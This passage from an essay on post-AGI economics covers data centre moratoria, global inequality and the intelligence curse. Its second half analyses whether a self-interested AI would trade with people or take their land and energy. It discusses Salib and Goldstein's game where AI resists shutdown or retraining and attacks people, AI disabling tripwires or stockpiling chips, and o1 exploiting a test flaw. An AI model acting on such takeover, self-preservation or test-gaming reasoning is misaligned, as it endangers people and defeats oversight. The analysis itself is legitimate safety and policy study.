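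The state's legislature had already passed a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* says the bill would pause permits for a year for data centres above 20 megawatts. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for data centres, which could keep utilities from passing on to households the costs of serving them. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to the governor in early December.

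Local governments have gone further than most states. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, it would last until federal safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared the gains and that data centres did not raise electricity prices. When they announced the bill in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress.

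A pause on new data centres gives more time to decide how to divide energy between people and AI after it ends, but does not settle the question. It also makes existing data centres more valuable, because their owners face less new competition.

### People in countries without AI industries

An American fund or basic income would probably pay only Americans. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to automated factories abroad, receive nothing from their owners and still have to pay world prices for food and fuel. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undo development strategies based on cheap labour and widen inequality between countries.

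Her own government might not be able to make up the loss. It could tax the AI services its residents buy, but a 10% tax would raise only $5 a year from someone who spends $50. Many poor countries also lack a system for paying benefits. The International Labour Organization estimates that fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries receive any social protection benefit. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that AGI could widen existing inequalities because its benefits depend on access to energy and compute and on working institutions.

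A country can own shares in foreign AI companies more easily than it can tax them. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and so profits from AI companies elsewhere. Poor countries have much less to invest, though some could earn more from minerals or land suited to solar power.

Companies can avoid a national cap on data centres by building abroad. The Sanders bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. The ban would make the cap harder to avoid, but it could also leave poorer countries with less compute of their own.

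### Whether governments would keep paying

All these arrangements depend on governments that could later abandon them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they need people's work. Once AI provides the revenue, they would have less reason to pay for schools or support the unemployed. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which countries that live on oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens. They also worry that a country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

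The paper *Position* (2026) draws the same comparison and concludes that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to. But it exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy, which earned about as much per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

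Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences partly to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers to share their oil wealth. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless, so they put more hope in democracy. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere.

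In the forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Another thought that a coup, propaganda or lobbying, each made easier by AI, would threaten people's control sooner than a gradual loss of economic power would. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier when people have no economic role. If they are right, voting may protect people less after AGI than it does now.

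Pensioners keep large transfers without working, but they live among voters who mostly work and expect to retire. No democracy has had to support a whole population whose work it did not need. Alaska is a small-scale test of whether payments survive when money is short. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. Later politicians have also paid less than the original formula required, but none has abolished the dividend, which nearly every voter receives.

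## Whether an AI system acting for itself would trade with people or take their resources

Taxes, public funds and caps on data centres protect people only if whoever controls the AI obeys the law. An AI system that acted for itself and was strong enough to ignore the law would let people keep their resources only if it gained by doing so or cared about people.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

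Yudkowsky's 2024 essay disputes the view that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large that one small planet would not matter to it. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth's light would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would still need a reason to pay.

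Trade could give a superintelligence a reason to leave people some sunlight. But someone can sell Arnault a biscuit for $77 only if he values it at more than that and can't get one more cheaply elsewhere. In the same way, people could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

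The amounts of energy involved support his argument. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 174,000 terawatts, or 22 megawatts per person. If the superintelligence turned a fifth of that into electricity, each person's share could run about 2,400 machines that each do one person's work, at the earlier estimate of 1.8 kilowatts per machine. For the superintelligence to gain more from trading with a person than from taking that person's share, the person's work would have to be worth more to it than the work of all 2,400 machines.

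Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a superintelligence would want all the Sun's energy instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He expects this mainly for commercial reasons. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Companies train AI to persist with hard problems, and he cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model as an example. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing system and used it to start the software and make it print the answer.

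That episode shows persistence at a task people had set, not a desire for unlimited energy. But an AI that could always pursue its goal a little further would have a use for more energy, and one such system would be enough to take the sunlight. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a less lazy one to do its work.

### A test for when trade protects people

The condition for trade to protect people can be written as a simple test. The formula and figures below are illustrations and do not come from Yudkowsky or his critics. A purely self-interested AI keeps people if

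*v* + *d* > *r*.

Here *v* is the value of people's work to the AI minus what it pays them, *d* is the cost of displacing them, spread over time, and *r* is what the AI could make with the resources people use. The cost of displacement includes weapons, damage and the risk of losing.

In the earlier energy example, a person needs 48 kWh a day and an AI can do the same work with 12. Suppose the person repairs servers, which frees 12 kWh a day for the AI's research. The person is very bad at research, and so has a strong comparative advantage in repairs. The AI gives the person goods in return that take 2.4 kWh to make, a fifth of what it saves. It gains 9.6 kWh, enough for 0.8 days of its work, so *v* is 0.8. But the AI could do four days of work with the person's 48 kWh, so *r* is 4. The AI does better by trading than by leaving the person alone, but it does best by taking the energy.

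| Situation | *v* | *d* | *r* | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy is scarce and displacing people is cheap | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | Takes the energy |
| Energy is scarce and displacing people is costly | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Trades |
| Chips are scarce and the AI has no use for more energy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | Trades |
| Chips are scarce and the AI wants people's land for chip factories | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | Takes the land |

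The person has the same comparative advantage in every row, so comparative advantage alone does not determine what the AI does. The third row is the world Smith hopes for, where there is a limit specific to AI. The fourth row shows why Newman asked what would stop someone from using people's resources to make more chips.

The less an AI discounts the future, the harder it is to deter, because it has to displace people only once but can use their resources indefinitely. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, a *d* of 5 represents a one-time loss of 36,500 days of work per person. If it discounts by 1%, the same loss adds 1 to the left side of the test, and the AI takes the energy.

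### What people could offer

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, raised similar objections in 2025 in response to Krier's web tool for dividing work between people and AI. In the tool, people provide furniture and therapy, which other people want but an AI probably does not. If people make nothing an AI wants, *v* is zero and there is no trade to protect them.

Lermen also pointed out that an AI might not need to break the law, because it could keep buying land and other essential resources until people had none left. It would also have no commercial reason to preserve breathable air or a mild climate if filling the planet with power stations and data centres was more profitable than trading with people.

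*On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that Lermen read far too much into comparative advantage and argued against a position nobody held. It adds that such disputes are almost always about how cheap and capable AI will become, and seldom about economics. That fairly describes the dispute over wages, but when the AI acts for itself, people also disagree about whether anything would make it respect property.

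### Ants and mosquitoes

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or leave our kitchens when asked. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, and she guesses that it could be hired for $5 a day. It could probably sweep a small cafeteria for that price, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

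Force would not get us most of what ants could do for us, since killing them would leave us only their dirt and crumbs. We do not trade with ants because they cannot understand an offer and probably could not keep a promise. AI systems can talk to us, so that obstacle would not apply to them.

Mosquitoes are a similar case. We can't make a deal with them, even though both sides would gain if we fed them stored cattle blood and they stopped biting us. Such a deal might even be cheaper than exterminating them, which would be very difficult and could harm other wildlife.

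These examples show that a huge difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. They are less useful for judging whether trade would protect people from AI, because ants and mosquitoes have very little that we want, whereas people occupy much of the world's best land and use a lot of energy. Native Americans could negotiate and did trade, yet they lost their land where settlers valued it more than furs.

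Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can, and that we would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She thinks this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, which would leave people some niche work in the meantime.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make a more detailed case for peaceful trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and misaligned, meaning that the systems have goals people do not want them to have.

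Under current law, an AI system acting for itself belongs to the company that made it. The company would want to switch it off or retrain it, because a system that shared more of the company's goals would be worth more. The AI would want to prevent this, since it could not achieve its goals if switched off. Governments would probably side with the company, so the AI would have reason to fear people in general.

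Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Attacks include people switching the AI off and the AI doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

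The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and each get 1,000, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

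Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People would still make the AI work for them, though they would treat it less harshly. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to let it keep more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. They would do this only if they kept more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

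### How much trade would have to add

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. Courts could then enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and each deal would leave both sides a little better off. An agreement not to attack would be unenforceable, because the winner of a war would control the courts or destroy them.

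In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3,000 from peace without trade, while attacking a peaceful partner yields 5,000. Trade therefore has to add more than 2,000 for peace to be the better choice. Each deal is worth 3 to each side, so 667 deals would be enough. Salib and Goldstein need 1,667 deals because they count only the gains from trade and leave out the original 3,000.

They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, an AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one deal a year, its discount would have to be below 0.06% a year.

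More seriously, the model treats trade as a continuing income but an attack as a one-time gain. An AI that seized people's power stations and land could keep using them. Both choices would then bring a continuing income, and a patient AI would have more reason to trade only if people's work was worth more to it than their resources.

The model also assumes that an attacker gives up everything it has earned from trade. In the appendix, each round of trade adds 4 to each side's total, while attacking a peaceful partner leaves the attacker with a total of 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12, so peace is better. But if the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Peace would then depend on neither side expecting trade to end soon. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round, but an AI that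 was rapidly becoming stronger might foresee the last round.

### Why both sides might still attack

Both sides attacking remains an equilibrium however valuable trade becomes, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An AI that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each must trust the other to help.

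These payoffs determine how much each side must trust the other to stay peaceful. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%.

| Value of lasting peace to each side | Highest chance of attack at which peace is still the better choice |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

When trade is barely valuable enough to keep the peace, a slight suspicion can therefore start a war. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, before AI becomes dangerous, partly to build trust. People could exploit a weak AI without paying it, so paying it would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intentions. The rights might be hard to take back, but Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite against AI if it seriously tried to overthrow them.

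They would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. People who expected an AI to become far stronger than them might attack it while they still could. Secrecy would make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But none of the people in these studies could copy themselves to replace their trading partners, as an AI might be able to.

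### Using comparative advantage to align AI

People and AI systems could trade resources as well as work, but the trade in resources would end once each resource belonged to whoever valued it most. Salib and Goldstein therefore accept that their proposal protects people in the long run only if human labour remains valuable to AI. People may stay better at some tasks for longer than many expect, for example because human hands are more sensitive than robots' grippers. When that advantage runs out, people would have to rely on comparative advantage.

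In one thought experiment, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers and has limited compute. It could maintain its own servers, but controlling the repair robots would take compute away from finding primes. It might therefore give people a vaccine formula in exchange for doing the repairs.

Like Smith, whom they cite, Salib and Goldstein think this works only if the limit is specific to AI. They write that if energy were scarce instead, the AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

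An online proposal based on their article would use this mechanism to align AI, or make it act in people's interests. The AI's developers would give it a goal it could never complete, such as finding primes. They would also make sure that doing the work it left to people would use more of its resources than providing the goods and services people wanted in return. The AI would then have a reason to learn what people want and provide it.

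A goal without end also gives the AI an endless use for people's resources. In the energy example, a person saves the prime-finding AI 12 kWh a day but uses 48 kWh that it could spend on finding primes. Making primes more valuable would not change this, because it raises the value of the energy saved and the energy used by the same proportion. Deceiving people might also take fewer resources than paying them. An AI that could complete its goal with modest resources would have less reason to hire people or to displace them.

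### AI much more powerful than people

Salib and Goldstein say that their argument fails for an AI that could defeat people using almost no resources and taking almost no risk, or that had so much compute and energy that it never had to choose between uses for them. If the first systems people considered for rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think only a nearly omnipotent AI would reach this point.

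The test above suggests that it would not. In the table's first row, the AI takes people's energy because the energy is worth more to it than the gains from trade and the cost of displacing people combined. Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade becomes more valuable as AI improves, because the AI's compute then has better uses. But, as with Smith's doctor, better AI can also lower the value of a person's work.

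They expect a very powerful AI to overcome energy shortages, perhaps by building fusion reactors, so that only compute would be scarce. People would be safer while this lasted, but an AI with plenty of energy could use it to make more chips until land, materials or energy became scarce again.

The losses from fighting may protect people for longer than the value of their work does. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting and would prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98%. People could then keep 2% at most, though 2% of a very rich economy might be plenty.

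In Yudkowsky's example, people need to keep far less, only the sunlight that reaches Earth. If taking that light carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of the superintelligence losing everything, its expected loss would be more than twice the light's value. But people might pose no threat to an AI that had surrounded the Sun. If they did pose a threat, for example because they could build a rival AI, leaving them alone could be riskier than taking the light.

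Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that an AI would harm itself by attacking people. One is a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, but the AI could stockpile chips or disable the system before attacking.

AI systems could also use their new rights to buy weapons or political influence and trade peacefully until they were strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein would forbid this, require the systems to report how they use compute, and ban them from improving themselves without human oversight. Fines could deter an AI from breaking these rules because it would have property to lose.

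Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise happen almost immediately, though they accept that the delay could make it much harder for people to win. This argument assumes that the alternative is war. If people could keep an AI under control or decide not to build it, giving it property would add a danger they could have avoided. Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban on such systems might be wise, but doubt that governments could enforce it.

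### Whether AI might spare people because it cares about them

An AI that cared about people might keep them alive even if their work was useless to it. Yudkowsky accepts this and limits his argument to superintelligences that do not care about people. The 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies use is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could easily supply that power, even if the Solar System were much smaller.

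If an AI would give up so little by leaving people their resources, very slight concern for them might be enough for it to do so. Some people are hopeful because language models learn from human writing and can already imitate kindness well. People would also be asking to keep what they already have, which is more modest than asking a billionaire for a gift. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence care about people, and a purely self-interested one would have no reason to treat the two requests differently.

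The AI would also have to care about what people want, because it could keep everyone alive on 800 gigawatts in conditions that nobody would choose.
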